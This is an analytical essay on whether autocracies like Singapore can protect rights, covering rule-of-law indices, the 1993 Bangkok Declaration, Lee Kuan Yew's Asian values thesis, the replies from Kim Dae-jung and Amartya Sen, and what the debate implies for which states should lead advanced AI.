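# Rights-respecting autocracy and the Asian values debate

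## Can rights be protected without democracy? The question and its terms

A rights-respecting autocracy is a state whose people cannot realistically vote their rulers out but which protects many individual rights in practice. Singapore, the usual example, holds regular elections, but one party has won every general election since 1959. The World Justice Project's yearly index compares how well the law restrains governments and protects people in 143 countries and jurisdictions. The *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025) ranks Singapore 16th, with a score of 0.78 out of 1, ahead of the United States, which ranks 27th with 0.68. Hong Kong, whose residents also cannot vote out their government, ranks 24th. Lum (2026), in *Singapore rises to 14th spot in global rule of law ranking*, reported that Singapore rose to 14th in the next edition and ranked second in the world for absence of corruption.

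These figures are broadly consistent with the ordinary view that democracy and rights go together. All fifteen countries above Singapore in the 2025 table are democracies, from Denmark at the top to Japan just ahead of it, and the last six places include Venezuela, Afghanistan, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Myanmar. Singapore is an exception, and the dispute is over how much an exception can prove.

In the 1990s the leaders of Singapore and some neighbouring countries defended their form of rule by appealing to "Asian values". They argued that Asian societies put order, family and community ahead of individual liberty, so Western civil and political rights suited them less well. The Indian economist Amartya Sen wrote the best-known reply. The dispute now bears on artificial intelligence, because one common reason for wanting democracies to lead in AI is that they protect people's rights.

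### Democracy, autocracy and three families of rights

Many political scientists use the definition of democracy from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines an electoral democracy as a country with free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, elected officials who actually hold power, and parties and candidates that can form and compete freely. It also needs enough freedom of speech, media and civil society to make the contest reasonably level. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that can check the executive, and a rule of law that secures equal civil liberties. By V-Dem's count, the world had 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, and 74% of the world's people lived in the autocracies.

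If free speech is part of the definition of democracy, then "democracies protect free speech better than autocracies" is partly true by definition, and Singapore could never have been a counterexample to that part. A narrower test leaves the question open. It counts a state as a democracy if voters can realistically remove the government, and as an autocracy if they cannot, even if it holds elections.

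Individual rights fall into three families.

- **Physical integrity rights** are rights against killing, torture, disappearance and arbitrary imprisonment by the state. A man whom the police arrest after a bar fight goes home the next morning with no injuries except the ones he came in with.
- **Civil liberties** are freedoms of speech, press, assembly, association, religion and private life. A commuter writes online that the transport minister is incompetent, and hears nothing from the police or from the minister's lawyers.
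- **Political rights** are the rights to vote, stand for office, form parties and remove the government by election. A shopkeeper who is tired of the mayor can stand against him, and a mayor who loses the count clears his desk.

An autocracy by definition denies political rights, or at least the most important one, the right to remove the government. The definition does not require it to violate physical integrity rights, such as by beating suspects, or civil liberties, such as by closing churches. In practice, these kinds of rights overlap. A government that jails a journalist without trial violates both her physical integrity rights and her civil liberties, and a single World Justice Project item covers both police violence against ordinary suspects and the harassment of dissidents and reporters.

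### The rights-based argument

An AI steward is a state that leads the development of the most advanced AI or controls its use. The rights-based argument for giving democracies this role has two premises:

1. The AI steward should be the state that best protects individual rights.
2. Democracies protect individual rights best.
3. So democracies should be the AI stewards.

Premise 1 is appealing because advanced AI would give its controller new means of watching and coercing people, and a government that already restrains itself when it has only police and prisons seems safer to trust with it. But most of the people affected by a steward's AI would be foreigners, and a government's treatment of its own citizens is only indirect evidence of how it would treat them. Even if premise 1 is true, premise 2 is a problem because it is a generalisation and it is unclear what kind.

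The premise that democracies protect rights better than autocracies may mean that every democracy does better than every autocracy. The conclusion then follows, but one autocracy with a better record than one democracy is enough to make the premise false. A defender would have to show that Singapore does worse than the United States, the Philippines, and every other democracy.

Perhaps the claim that rights need democracy means only that democracies protect rights better on average. Singapore does not contradict that claim, and the World Justice Project's table fits it well. But it does not follow that a particular democracy protects rights better than a particular autocracy. Nurses know more first aid than accountants on average, but if an accountant is a volunteer paramedic and a nurse has worked in hospital billing for twenty years, anyone who knows this will call the accountant for first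 aid.

Or perhaps it means that the world's best protector of rights is a democracy. This is very likely true, and together with premise 1 it gives a valid argument for making Denmark the AI steward. But Denmark is not among the few states that could lead in advanced AI, and the choice among those few depends on each country's record.

A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that stewardship would last for years, while a record describes the past. Voters who can dismiss a government have a way of stopping abuses that an autocrat's subjects lack, so a country's type of regime may be a guide to its next decade even for someone who already knows this year's score. The reply depends on the security of rights, meaning how far their protection would survive a change of ruler, or of a ruler's mind, rather than how good it is now. Some evidence for it comes from *Freedom in the World 2026*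 (2026), the annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House, which rates countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005, 76 kept that rating throughout the next twenty years. Hungary, one of the eleven that did not, fell from 93 points out of 100 to 65. A fair test would also need the survival rate for autocracies with good records, but there are too few of them to yield a reliable one. The rights-based argument therefore remains available, but as an uncertain prediction about particular countries, which evidence about those countries could defeat.

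The comparison also depends heavily on which rights are counted. Suppose physical integrity, civil liberties and political rights are each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted equally. An autocracy with perfect scores on the first two and zero on political rights averages 0.67, while a democracy with full political rights and 0.6 on each of the other two averages 0.73. If political rights are excluded, the autocracy leads by 1 to 0.6. Defenders of democracy are entitled to count political rights, which are on any standard list of rights. But if democracy scores higher only because of them, the argument is largely about who chose the government rather than how safe people are from the police or how freely they can speak, and it would be better to argue that point directly.

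### The argument from procedural legitimacy

A government has procedural legitimacy when its title to rule comes from how people chose it and from their power to remove it, whatever its results. This gives a second route to the same conclusion:

1. The AI steward should be a government that its own people chose and can remove.
2. Only democracies have such governments.
3. So democracies should be the AI stewards.

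Even a perfect rights record could not refute this argument, because its second premise is true by definition. The premise would still hold if Singapore's police never made another mistake, just as a thief who maintains a car more carefully than its owner did still does not own it.

The drawback of that immunity is that someone who relies on procedural legitimacy alone must prefer a democracy whose police kill suspects in large numbers to an autocracy whose police do not. The problem of foreigners also returns in a sharper form. An election in one country entitles its government to rule that country, but it is hard to see how it could entitle that government to govern a technology that affects everybody else, who had no vote. A defender can answer that a government some people can dismiss is still better than one that nobody can. That is plausible, but the most natural explanation is that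 such a government will behave better, which makes the record relevant again.

In a particular case, the procedural argument depends on facts about elections, so one of the two arguments can weaken in a country while the other still holds. Nord and colleagues concluded that the United States ceased to be a liberal democracy in 2025 while its elections remained largely unaffected, which weakens the rights-based case for American stewardship but not the procedural one. People who favour democratic leadership in AI often use both arguments without separating them. A simple way to find out which one someone holds is to ask whether they would change their mind if the autocracy were good enough and the democracy bad enough.

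### How the three indices are made

Comparing records requires some way of measuring them, and three indices do most of this work. Their makers count different things.

For its 2025 rule of law index, the World Justice Project drew on answers from more than 215,000 members of the public and over 4,100 responses from legal practitioners and scholars. It aims to capture how people have "experienced and perceived" the rule of law. It sorts the results into 44 sub-factors under eight factors. Three concern the government itself (constraints on its powers, freedom from corruption and openness), two concern civil and criminal justice, and the other three are fundamental rights, order and security, and the enforcement of regulations. A country's overall score is the average of its eight factor scores.

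This weighting matters for Singapore. Fundamental rights are one factor in eight, with the same weight as order and security. Clean administration counts several times, because the factors for civil and criminal justice each include an item on corruption, in addition to the factor devoted to it. Free expression is also partly double-counted, since an item under constraints on government powers has the same description as the one under fundamental rights. Elections count mainly under one of the six items on constraints, which covers whether officials take office by the rules of the constitution, through election or appointment. The integrity of the vote is part of that item only "where elections take place". If the six items count equally, this one makes up one forty-eighth of the overall score, or about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a gap of 0.10 between Singapore and the United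 States in 2025.

A government can therefore score well overall even when one factor is weak or weakening. In *法治指數香港排名前列* (2026), a Chinese-language news release from the Information Services Department, the Hong Kong government welcomed the city's 24th place in the 2026 index and pointed out that it ranked ahead of some Western countries that criticise its human rights record. According to the release, Hong Kong was in the world's top ten for absence of corruption and for order and security, while its rankings for fundamental rights and criminal justice had slipped slightly. Because the overall rank combines these factors, it is a poor answer to criticism of the city's human rights record.

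Freedom House's method is closer to a direct measure of rights. It scores 195 countries and 13 territories from 0 to 4 on each of 25 indicators. Ten indicators cover political rights, for a maximum of 40 points, and fifteen cover civil liberties, for a maximum of 60. Protection from state violence falls under civil liberties rather than in a separate category for physical integrity. An autocracy with no political rights and perfect civil liberties would therefore score 60 out of 100. However, Freedom House gives the two totals equal weight when it classifies a country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free, so the same hypothetical autocracy would get half the maximum for that purpose.

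Freedom House also tries to assess the freedoms people actually have, whoever is responsible for their loss. Burkina Faso's score fell by 5 points in 2025, partly because of attacks by Islamist insurgents and mass killings by the state's own forces and allied militias. A government that cannot protect its citizens from armed groups may lose points for abuses it did not commit. This can favour an orderly autocracy over a violent democracy, though the 40 points for political rights strongly favour the democracy.

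V-Dem relies on more than 4,200 scholars and other specialists for a dataset that covers over 600 attributes of political life in 202 countries and territories, going back to 1789. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines an electoral component (the quality of elections, individual rights, and freedom of expression, the media and association) with a liberal one (checks on the executive, civil liberties, the rule of law, and independent courts and legislatures). A state without real electoral competition cannot score near the top, however good its courts are. This is appropriate for an index of democracy, but it means that a low score alone cannot show that a state treats people badly. V-Dem also recalculates the whole dataset every year, so figures from different editions are not safe to compare.

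India and China show how much ratings can differ between organisations. The World Justice Project's 2025 index scores the two almost equally, with India at 0.49 and China at 0.48, but Freedom House gave India 62 points and China 9 for the same year. Nord and colleagues classify both countries as autocracies. Most of the disagreement comes from what each organisation counts. Freedom House gives much more weight to party competition and a critical press than the World Justice Project does. In the World Justice Project's index, a state can offset low scores on these with high scores for public order, effective regulation or courts that enforce contracts.

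Some of the difference may also come from who answers. A resident who has never tried to organise a march may have no complaint about freedom of assembly, while a specialist in the country's politics will know what happened to those who did. Residents of an autocracy may be careful about what they tell an interviewer. But they know how the local police behave and whether a clerk expects a bribe, which a panel of academics may know only at second hand.

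## The Asian values thesis: the Bangkok Declaration and Lee Kuan Yew

The Asian values thesis entered official policy in Singapore as a worry that people were losing those values. In October 1988 Goh Chok Tong, then the first deputy prime minister, told the youth wing of the ruling People's Action Party that exposure to the West was turning Singaporeans from communitarians into individualists. According to a history by Singapore's National Library Board, Goh thought this would damage social cohesion and economic competitiveness, and proposed a "national ideology" to prevent it.

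A committee under Lee Hsien Loong, then trade minister and later prime minister, developed the idea into the Prime Minister's Office's *White Paper on Shared Values* (1991). Parliament adopted five values after two days of debate. Singaporeans were to put the nation before their own community and society before themselves, treat the family as society's basic unit, support and respect each individual, settle disputes by consensus, and keep the peace between races and religions. Members had amended two items in the draft. They added "respect" for the individual because some thought the list put too much emphasis on the nation, and they replaced "consensus instead of contention" with "consensus not conflict" because the original wording could have implied suppressing dissent. The committee had left democracy off the list, reasoning that the values concerned the individual's relation to society.

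Schools then taught the values in civics lessons. The values still have some political relevance. *Want a "we first" society?* (Thomas and Lee, 2025) connects them with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's recent call for Singaporeans to put "we" first.

Goh complained that Singaporeans, given the choice, were drifting away from Asian values, which counts against the idea that these are simply the values Asians have. A defender can reply that good habits need upkeep, and that democracies teach civics too. But in that case Asian values are values a government has decided to promote, and its citizens may reasonably disagree about whether it should.

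### Bangkok and Vienna, 1993

The thesis became a diplomatic position when the United Nations prepared for its first world conference on human rights in 25 years. Asian governments met in Bangkok from 29 March to 2 April 1993 to agree on a common position. *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings* (Walsh, 1993) lists 34 participants, including Cyprus, Syria, Iran, India, North Korea, Japan and Samoa, with no obvious culture in common.

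The United Nations' *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), usually called the Bangkok Declaration, is milder than its reputation. The governments that adopted it reaffirmed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but with reservations. They opposed making aid conditional on human rights (Article 4), stressed sovereignty and non-interference and rejected the use of human rights "as an instrument of political pressure" (Article 5), and claimed every country's right to determine its own political system (Article 6). In Article 8, the most controversial, they recognised human rights as universal but asked that they be considered in light of "national and regional particularities" and differences of history, culture and religion.

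The Bangkok Declaration called the right to development universal and inalienable, and blamed the world economy for the main obstacles to it. It also named poverty as a major hindrance to the enjoyment of human rights. Yet Article 10 committed the governments that adopted it to giving "equal emphasis to all categories of human rights", which is hard to reconcile with postponing free speech until people are rich.

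Walsh, who worked for the Australian Council for Overseas Aid, thought the document "more a manifesto about states rights than human rights". But the governments were not united behind it. Japan's delegation said that expressing concern about grave violations was not interference, and twice told the meeting that Japan would consider basic human rights when giving aid.

Bilahari Kausikan, a Singaporean diplomat who helped draft Article 8, later said in *1990s 'Asian values' advocate Bilahari explains the real reason* (Kausikan, 2014) that Singapore had feared the new Clinton administration would build its relations with China around human rights and unsettle the whole region. Singapore joined the argument to buy time and to give Washington a broader target than China. A bad or mixed motive does not make an argument false, but it is a reason not to treat the 1993 declarations as evidence of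 what Asians value.

A few days before the governments adopted the Bangkok Declaration, about 240 people from 110 non-governmental organisations in the region met in the same city and adopted a rival declaration. They held that "universal human rights standards are rooted in many cultures", that speaking up for rights does not encroach on sovereignty, and that governments may not bargain one set of rights against another. They shared much of the governments' grievance against the West, blaming imperialism and international financial institutions for abuses in the region and warning that "one dollar, one vote" is not democracy. But they drew the opposite conclusion about rights. The activists were unelected and could not speak for Asia any more than the governments of Iraq and Myanmar could, but their meeting showed that Asians disagreed among themselves about rights.

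The world conference met in Vienna that June and adopted the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration* (1993). The delegates kept the phrase about particularities but added that all states, whatever their political, economic and cultural systems, have a duty to protect all human rights. They called the universality of those rights "beyond question" and their protection "a legitimate concern of the international community". They also accepted the right to development, but said that a lack of development does not justify curtailing other rights. This was a diplomatic defeat for the stronger versions of the Asian case, but it did not settle whether the case was sound, and its best defenders argued it outside the conference.

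### Lee Kuan Yew and Bilahari Kausikan

Lee Kuan Yew was Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990. In 1994 the American magazine *Foreign Affairs* published *Culture Is Destiny*, a long interview with him by Fareed Zakaria. When Zakaria asked what was wrong with the American system, Lee answered that it was not his business to say, but that it was his business to warn people against foisting their system on societies it did not suit.

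Lee argued that people can enjoy freedom only in an ordered state. He said Americans had let the individual's right "to behave or misbehave as he pleases" grow at the expense of order, leading to guns, drugs, violent crime and vagrancy. In his view, East Asians, by whom he meant Koreans, Japanese, Chinese and Vietnamese, see a person as part of a family, then of an extended family, then of a wider society. He said Chinese people had relied on their families to survive as dynasties rose and fell, so they learned not to expect the government to do what families do better. Lee also credited much of the region's growth to this culture's thrift, hard work and respect for learning.

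Lee's favourite example was drug policy. The United States had sent troops to seize the president of Panama and tried him in Florida. Singapore passed a law allowing police to demand a urine test from anyone behaving suspiciously, and anyone who fails goes straight into treatment. Lee could not understand why Americans accepted the invasion of Panama but would sue over a urine test.

Lee was in some ways less dogmatic than his reputation suggests. He did not think there was an "Asian model", he admired American openness in argument and the accountability of American officials, and he said that Singapore would have stayed backward without the good points of the West. But on other matters he went further than most of his admirers would. He was not convinced that one man, one vote was the best system, and preferred to give men over 40 with families two votes. He also suggested that peoples who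 had lived apart for thousands of years differed in their "neurological development", but offered no evidence for this in the interview.

Kausikan put the official case more carefully. He had published "Asia's Different Standard" in *Foreign Policy* in 1993. In *An East Asian Approach to Human Rights*, Kausikan (1996) conceded that no culture excuses murder or torture, and that no country claims torture as part of its heritage. But he thought fewer rights were truly universal than Westerners assumed, and that countries could legitimately differ on the rest. He proposed a universal core made up of the rights that a state may not suspend under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, even in an emergency, perhaps together with the right to development.

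That proposal is narrower than it sounds. The Covenant's list of rights that cannot be suspended in an emergency includes the bans on arbitrary killing, torture and slavery, and freedom of thought and religion. It omits freedom of speech and assembly, the right to vote, and the right not to be detained arbitrarily. On Kausikan's standard, most physical integrity rights would be universal, while political rights and most civil liberties would depend on local judgement. He added that governments should answer to their people through periodic free and fair elections, and maintained that Singapore's government did.

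### Four different claims

Lee, Kausikan and the governments at Bangkok drew on at least four claims:

1. Values differ from one culture to another.
2. Order is a precondition of freedom.
3. Economic development comes before civil and political rights.
4. Outsiders have no standing to judge.

Speakers often treated the claims in the Asian values thesis as one, but any of them can be true even if the others are false, and none by itself justifies jailing an editor.

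Values plainly differ between cultures in some ways, but this alone does not justify restricting speech. Most people in the country would also have to want the restriction, they would have to keep wanting it after hearing the case against it, and their wanting it would have to entitle them to silence those who disagree. Whether people would still want the restriction after a fair hearing is difficult to establish, because the restriction suppresses the evidence. A ban on an opposition newspaper makes a difference only if some people want to read it.

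Kawamura (1997), in *Human Rights and the 'Asian' Perspective*, pointed out that Confucian duties belonged to societies in which people rarely changed their station and the central government had limited power over daily life. A duty of deference is different when the ruler has a modern police force. Kawamura also objected to the way Asian ministers in 1993 commonly balanced individual rights against the "rights of the nation". Human rights exist to protect people from those in power, who usually also decide what the nation's rights require.

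The claim about order is harder to dismiss, because free speech is not worth much in a civil war. But order justifies banning a newspaper or party only if it poses a real threat to order, milder measures such as prosecuting actual violence are inadequate, and the ban ends when the danger does. Lee's examples do not establish any of these conditions. A compulsory urine test may well reduce heroin use, but it has no bearing on whether someone may criticize the finance minister.

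Kausikan argued that if Singapore let people denigrate its institutions and voice racist sentiments as freely as Americans may, its institutions might weaken, racial tension might rise and growth might fail, and no Western critic would suffer the consequences. His argument is strongest on racial incitement, which is dangerous in a small multi-ethnic city, and weakest on the courts. He defended the contempt conviction of Christopher Lingle, an American academic who had written that some governments in the region used "a compliant judiciary to bankrupt opposition politicians", on the grounds that the public must keep its faith in the judges. But that faith is worth keeping only if the judges deserve it, and punishing people who doubt them removes one way of finding out whether they do.

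Indonesia's chief delegate at Bangkok argued for putting development first by asking how people can express opinions freely if they are illiterate. But people who cannot read can still voice opinions, such as accusing a tax collector of theft. Kawamura granted that rights cost money, because police must be trained and judges paid, but noted that Singapore and Malaysia already had very efficient administrations, so a lack of resources could not explain their restrictions. Kausikan rejected the argument that people must wait for rights until their country is richer and denied that poverty could ever justify torture.

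The development claim can justify restrictions only if freedom slows growth, which has to be judged from the history of South Korea and Taiwan under dictatorship, and only if the restrictions eventually end. *Asia's Fate*, an essay in The National Interest attacking what it called the "Singapore School", complained that the argument had no sunset clause. Lee had given varying answers. He suggested in one place that Asians might need a hundred years before they could be trusted with Western-style freedoms, and in another that ninety years might be enough for China, India and Indonesia, and thirty for South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. More than thirty years have now passed, so Singapore's wait is over by the shorter estimate.

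The complaint about outsiders is partly a charge of hypocrisy. Kawamura thought the charge was fair because Western governments applied their standards selectively. But criticism can be correct even when the critic is hypocritical.

Kausikan's version is better. He accepted that a country's treatment of its citizens is no longer its business alone, but wanted outsiders to confine themselves to gross violations. He argued that Singaporeans should make the choice because they bear the risks of any change in their laws, and that they can vote the government out if enough of them disagree with it. This is a strong argument against foreign coercion, but it undermines itself as a defence of restrictions on the opposition, because Singaporeans can make the choice only if the government's opponents are free to organise and put their case. The defence therefore works only where people have freely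 accepted the restrictions. Whether Singaporeans have done so depends on the country's rights record, and an appeal to sovereignty cannot settle it.

### Kim Dae-jung's reply

Kim Dae-jung, the South Korean opposition leader whom a military court had sentenced to death in 1980, answered Lee in *Foreign Affairs* later in 1994. In *Is Culture Destiny?*, Kim (1994) agreed that nobody should foist an alien system on a society in which it will not work, but he denied that democracy was alien to Asia.

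Kim's historical argument begins with the Chinese philosopher Mencius, who taught almost two thousand years before John Locke that a king holds a mandate to govern for the good of the people, and that they may overthrow him if he governs badly. Mencius ranked the people first, the country second and the king third. The native Korean religion of Tonghak went further, teaching that "man is heaven", and inspired nearly half a million peasants to revolt in 1894. Kim also cited the examinations by which China and Korea chose officials for nearly a thousand years, and their powerful boards of censors, which checked the monarch's misrule. Confucian scholars learned that criticizing a ruler who erred was a paramount duty.

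This refutes the idea that Asian tradition teaches only obedience, but it does not show that the tradition was democratic. Mencius allowed the people to rebel against a tyrant, whereas an election lets them remove a ruler who is only disappointing, and without bloodshed. Kim himself called the electoral system Europe's greatest accomplishment. By Kim's own account, the examinations were for an aristocratic class of a little over a tenth of the population. His example of the early rule of law, the Qin dynasty, is also an odd choice, since Chinese tradition remembers its founder for burning books. Zakaria, who was also unpersuaded by Lee, remarked of cultures that "one finds in them what one wants", and a long enough history contains examples to support almost any view.

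Kim's evidence from his own century was stronger. Japan and India had practised democracy since soon after the Second World War, and most of the other Asian countries he listed had since become democracies, with interruptions. If Lee meant that democracy will not work in East Asia, a few working democracies are enough to refute him. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all Confucian societies of the kind he had in mind, have now been democracies for decades. Kim's forecast that democracy would take root throughout Asia around the turn of the century has proved less accurate. Nord and colleagues now classify India, one of his two long-standing democracies, as an autocracy.

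Kim also pointed out a contradiction in Lee's argument. Lee had said that Eastern governments leave to the family what the family does best. Kim replied that South Korea required every household to attend a monthly neighbourhood meeting to receive government directives, and that Singapore's government regulated chewing gum, spitting and littering. He argued that Singapore would not need so much policing if families could keep order by themselves.

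Much of Lee's case survives all this, however, because it was never about culture. A Singaporean can accept that Koreans run a successful democracy and still believe that Singapore is safer and better administered as it is. Kim answered that policies people have not consented to will "never be effective", but Singapore's safe streets suggest otherwise. Kim's argument shows that Asians can govern themselves democratically, which defeats the thesis as a general claim about Asia, but it leaves open whether a particular country would be better governed as a democracy.

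### What Asians tell pollsters

The views of philosophers and ministers are poor evidence of what ordinary people think. The German political scientist Christian Welzel has tested the Asian values thesis using the World Values Surveys, in which national samples, generally of a thousand people or more, answer the same questions in countries around the world. He measured what he calls emancipative values, the weight that people give to free choice, equal opportunity and having a say in decisions. Asian publics tended to give these less weight than Western ones. But such values grew stronger with education and modernisation in Asia, as they did elsewhere, and Asians who held them had a more liberal idea of democracy, as did people on other continents. Lee was right that there was a difference, but it looks more like one of degree, which shrinks as countries develop, than a permanent difference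 between civilisations.

The Asian Barometer, a series of surveys that began in 2001, gives Lee's side better evidence. Large majorities in most of the region have said that they want democracy, but when asked what democracy means, many of the same people describe honest and competent government that looks after its people, rather than elections and civil liberties. Someone who defines democracy this way could support it and still be content with a ruling party that never loses. These answers therefore do not show that Asians want what Kim wanted for them, or that they want the government to restrict its critics, which the thesis would need to show.

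### The thesis after 1997

Until 1997, economic growth was the most persuasive argument for the thesis. That July, Thailand's currency collapsed, and the crisis spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Commentators who had praised Asian loyalty to family and friends began to call it cronyism. In December, South Koreans elected Kim Dae-jung president. In May 1998, President Suharto of Indonesia, whose delegates at Bangkok had argued for putting development first, resigned after three decades in power.

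The crisis was weaker evidence about autocracy than the change of mood suggested. It struck Thailand and South Korea, which were democracies by then, as well as Indonesia, and Singapore came through it comparatively well. But it did discredit the practice of inferring a culture's virtues from an economic boom. Zakaria had seen the flaw in this reasoning three years earlier, when he asked whether Confucianism, if it explained East Asia's success, did not also explain the four centuries of stagnation before it. The sociologist Max Weber had argued that Confucianism held back capitalism.

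Defenders of a version of the thesis now rely less on economic growth and more on arguments about institutions. The best known is Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has taught in China for many years. In *The China Model* (2015) he defends political meritocracy, in which people elect their local leaders but higher posts go to officials chosen by examination and by their record in lower posts. He argues that voters often know little about policy and have weak reasons to care about future generations or foreigners. This criticism is fair, but it favours meritocracy only if selectors reward ability rather than loyalty and someone can remove them when they do not. Even then, the argument does not support censorship, because selectors who want to promote the best governors have good reason to want an honest press in the provinces.

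Joseph Chan, a political philosopher from Hong Kong, starts from the same tradition but reaches a position much closer to Kim's. In *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), he accepts the Confucian view that nobody needs to insist on rights in a good relationship, whether within a family or between rulers and people. But he argues that people need rights to fall back on when relationships go wrong. On his account, a Confucian has no reason to give up rights under good rulers, because the next rulers may be bad. The educationalist Tan (2012), in *'Our Shared Values' in Singapore*, also rejects on Confucian grounds the White Paper's view that individual rights are opposed to the national interest.

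## Amartya Sen's critique

Lee's critics included Kim Dae-jung, a politician whom a dictatorship had nearly executed, and the economist Amartya Sen. Sen had seen the Bengal famine of 1943 as a child, had spent much of his career studying the causes of famine, and would win the Nobel Prize in 1998. In *Human Rights and Asian Values* (Sen, 1997), a lecture he gave about five weeks before Thailand's currency collapsed, he disputed two defences of authoritarian rule in Asia. The first was that such rule promotes economic development, a claim he called the Lee hypothesis and thought was based on a few hand-picked countries. The second, which took up most of the lecture, was that Asians value freedom less than Westerners do.

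### The 1997 lecture, step by step

About 60% of the world's people live in Asia, and Sen thought it was Eurocentric to expect them to share one set of values. Even a single country's values are hard to generalize about. The almanac he cited listed 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists in Japan, out of a population of 124 million, because many Japanese are both.

Sen recognized that Asian societies, though diverse, might still share a distrust of individual liberty. Testing this means looking for liberty in their traditions, and Sen thought people usually started from a mistake. They took the modern idea that every person is entitled to freedom and assumed that the West had always had it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin could find no clear statement of individual liberty anywhere in the ancient world. The sociologist Orlando Patterson disagreed, pointing to Greece, Rome and Christianity,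 but Sen read Patterson's evidence as showing support for only some parts of the idea and only some people's liberty.

Sen divided the belief that a good society guarantees freedom to everyone into two parts: that freedom matters for those who count, and that everyone counts. Aristotle argued at length for the value of freedom but excluded women and slaves. Tolerance can be divided in the same way, since a ruler may tolerate some unorthodox opinions without thinking that everyone's opinions deserve tolerance. Nobody in the East or West held all of these beliefs together before the Enlightenment, so a fair comparison looks at which of them each tradition held. Comparing the European Convention on Human Rights with the sayings of Confucius means comparing two periods as much as two civilisations.

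Authoritarian passages in Asian texts prove little, because every old tradition has them. Sen doubted that Confucius was more authoritarian than Plato or St Augustine, whom nobody cites as evidence that Europeans are unsuited to free speech. A lack of opposing views in Asian traditions would support the Asian values thesis, but Sen easily found such views.

When a disciple asked how to serve a prince, Confucius answered, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." He also advised people under a bad government to speak softly but keep acting boldly. In Sen's best example, a governor boasted to Confucius of a man so upright that he had denounced his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replied that among his people fathers and sons cover up for each other, and that this was integrity. Defenders of Asian values usually treat loyalty to the family and obedience to the state as part of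 one outlook, but Confucius knew that they could conflict, and he sided with the family. Singapore's five shared values include both loyalties but give no guidance on which to follow when they conflict.

Sen found more support for his argument in India. In the third century BC the emperor Ashoka, who ruled most of the subcontinent, conquered the kingdom of Kalinga and was horrified by the slaughter. He became a Buddhist and had his views on good government carved in stone around the country. In one edict he declared that other people's sects all deserve reverence for one reason or another, and that a man who disparages them out of attachment to his own does his own sect the worst injury. Ashoka extended this tolerance to everyone, including the "forest people" who lived outside settled society, which is closer to equal tolerance than anything Sen cites from ancient Greece.

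Akbar, the Mughal emperor who reigned from 1556 to 1605, decreed in the early 1590s that nobody should interfere with anyone on account of religion. People could adopt any faith they pleased, and Hindus who had been forced to convert to Islam could return to Hinduism. The Inquisition was active in Europe at the time. Sen reports that Akbar's liberalism had limits. If a young Hindu woman left home for a Muslim lover, the same decrees required officials to return her to her father's family by force.

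Another of Sen's examples shows a weakness in this method. Kautilya, a minister to Ashoka's grandfather, wrote a treatise on government that prescribes heavy penalties for forcing upper-class people into bondage but accepts the slavery of those who are already slaves. Sen counts this as valuing freedom within a narrow circle, as the Greeks did. But by that standard most slave-owning societies have valued freedom, and it would be hard to find a tradition that has not. The method works well for showing the limits of the West's ancient liberalism, but it provides weaker evidence that liberty had deep roots in Asia. Democracy is a further difficulty, because in a later essay Sen himself traced its origin to ancient Greece, with only piecemeal efforts elsewhere. Asian traditions largely lacked this component, although Athens is only weakly connected to the modern West, since its democracy collapsed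 and Europeans then did without one for most of two thousand years.

The lecture ends by addressing the complaint about Western interference. Lee had pointed out that Singapore was not a client state of America. Sen welcomed this but asked what it had to do with the rights of Singaporeans. On his account, people have human rights because they are human, not because they are citizens of a particular country, so a government cannot cancel those rights and foreign support does not make them less valid. If police beat a printer over a pamphlet, the printer's complaint is equally valid whether or not the American ambassador takes it up, and whatever the ambassador's motives are.

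This argument refutes the idea that a right becomes suspect when Westerners champion it. Sen's main example of a human right in the lecture is the right not to be tortured, so the argument is less effective against Kausikan, who had already accepted that torture is wrong everywhere. The governments at Bangkok and their critics disagreed mostly about newspapers, opposition parties and votes, and Sen needed a further argument for those.

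### What democracy is good for

In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999), Sen defines a universal value as one that people anywhere may have reason to hold, whether or not they hold it now. He does not require universal acceptance, because he could think of no value that everybody accepts, not even motherhood. Gandhi, for example, called non-violence a universal value although he knew that people were violent.

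Sen thinks people have three reasons to value democracy. It has intrinsic value, because taking part in the political life of one's community is part of living well, and exclusion from it is a loss even under a competent government. It is instrumentally useful, because governments listen to people who can criticise them and vote them out. It is also constructive, because people learn what they value, and even what they need, by arguing with one another. His example of the constructive role is Kerala, a highly literate state in southern India, where public debate about family size and the lives of young women helped to bring the fertility rate down without coercion to 1.7 children per woman, compared with 1.9 in China.

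These reasons apply differently to an autocracy that respects many rights. It must at least partly fail on the intrinsic one, because its people cannot choose their government. But Sen treats political participation as one part of human freedom. He offers no way to weigh it against other parts, such as safety from the police, so a person who would trade a vote for an honest police force is not making a logical mistake.

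The constructive role of democracy is a serious problem for the Asian values thesis, because a government that restricts debate helps to form the preferences it then cites in its own defence. Yet this role depends mostly on open discussion and rather little on voting. A country with free newspapers, universities and churches but no competitive elections could have a good deal of such discussion. This is therefore an argument for civil liberties, and it counts against an autocracy only to the extent that the autocracy restricts them.

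Sen also rejected the view that poor people want bread and not votes. In the mid-1970s an Indian government suspended many civil and political rights under an "emergency", partly justifying this with the same view. One of the poorest electorates in the world then voted it out in an election fought largely on that issue. One election doesn't show what all the world's poor want, but it is better evidence than the government's own claims.

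### The famine claim

The instrumental role is the one that can be tested against history. Sen claimed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press.

Sen's explanation begins with the fact that famines are fairly easy to prevent. Their victims are the very poor, who starve because they can no longer afford food, so a government can save most of them by giving them paid work. It will do this if newspapers alert it in time and it risks losing the next election by doing nothing.

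India is Sen's main example. In the late nineteenth century the British drew up Famine Codes, which set out a procedure for relief. In 1943 the authorities in Bengal avoided declaring a famine because a declaration would have obliged them to follow the codes, and about three million people died. Independent India inherited the procedures, but its governments also had to face voters. It has since had several disastrous harvests but no famine on that scale.

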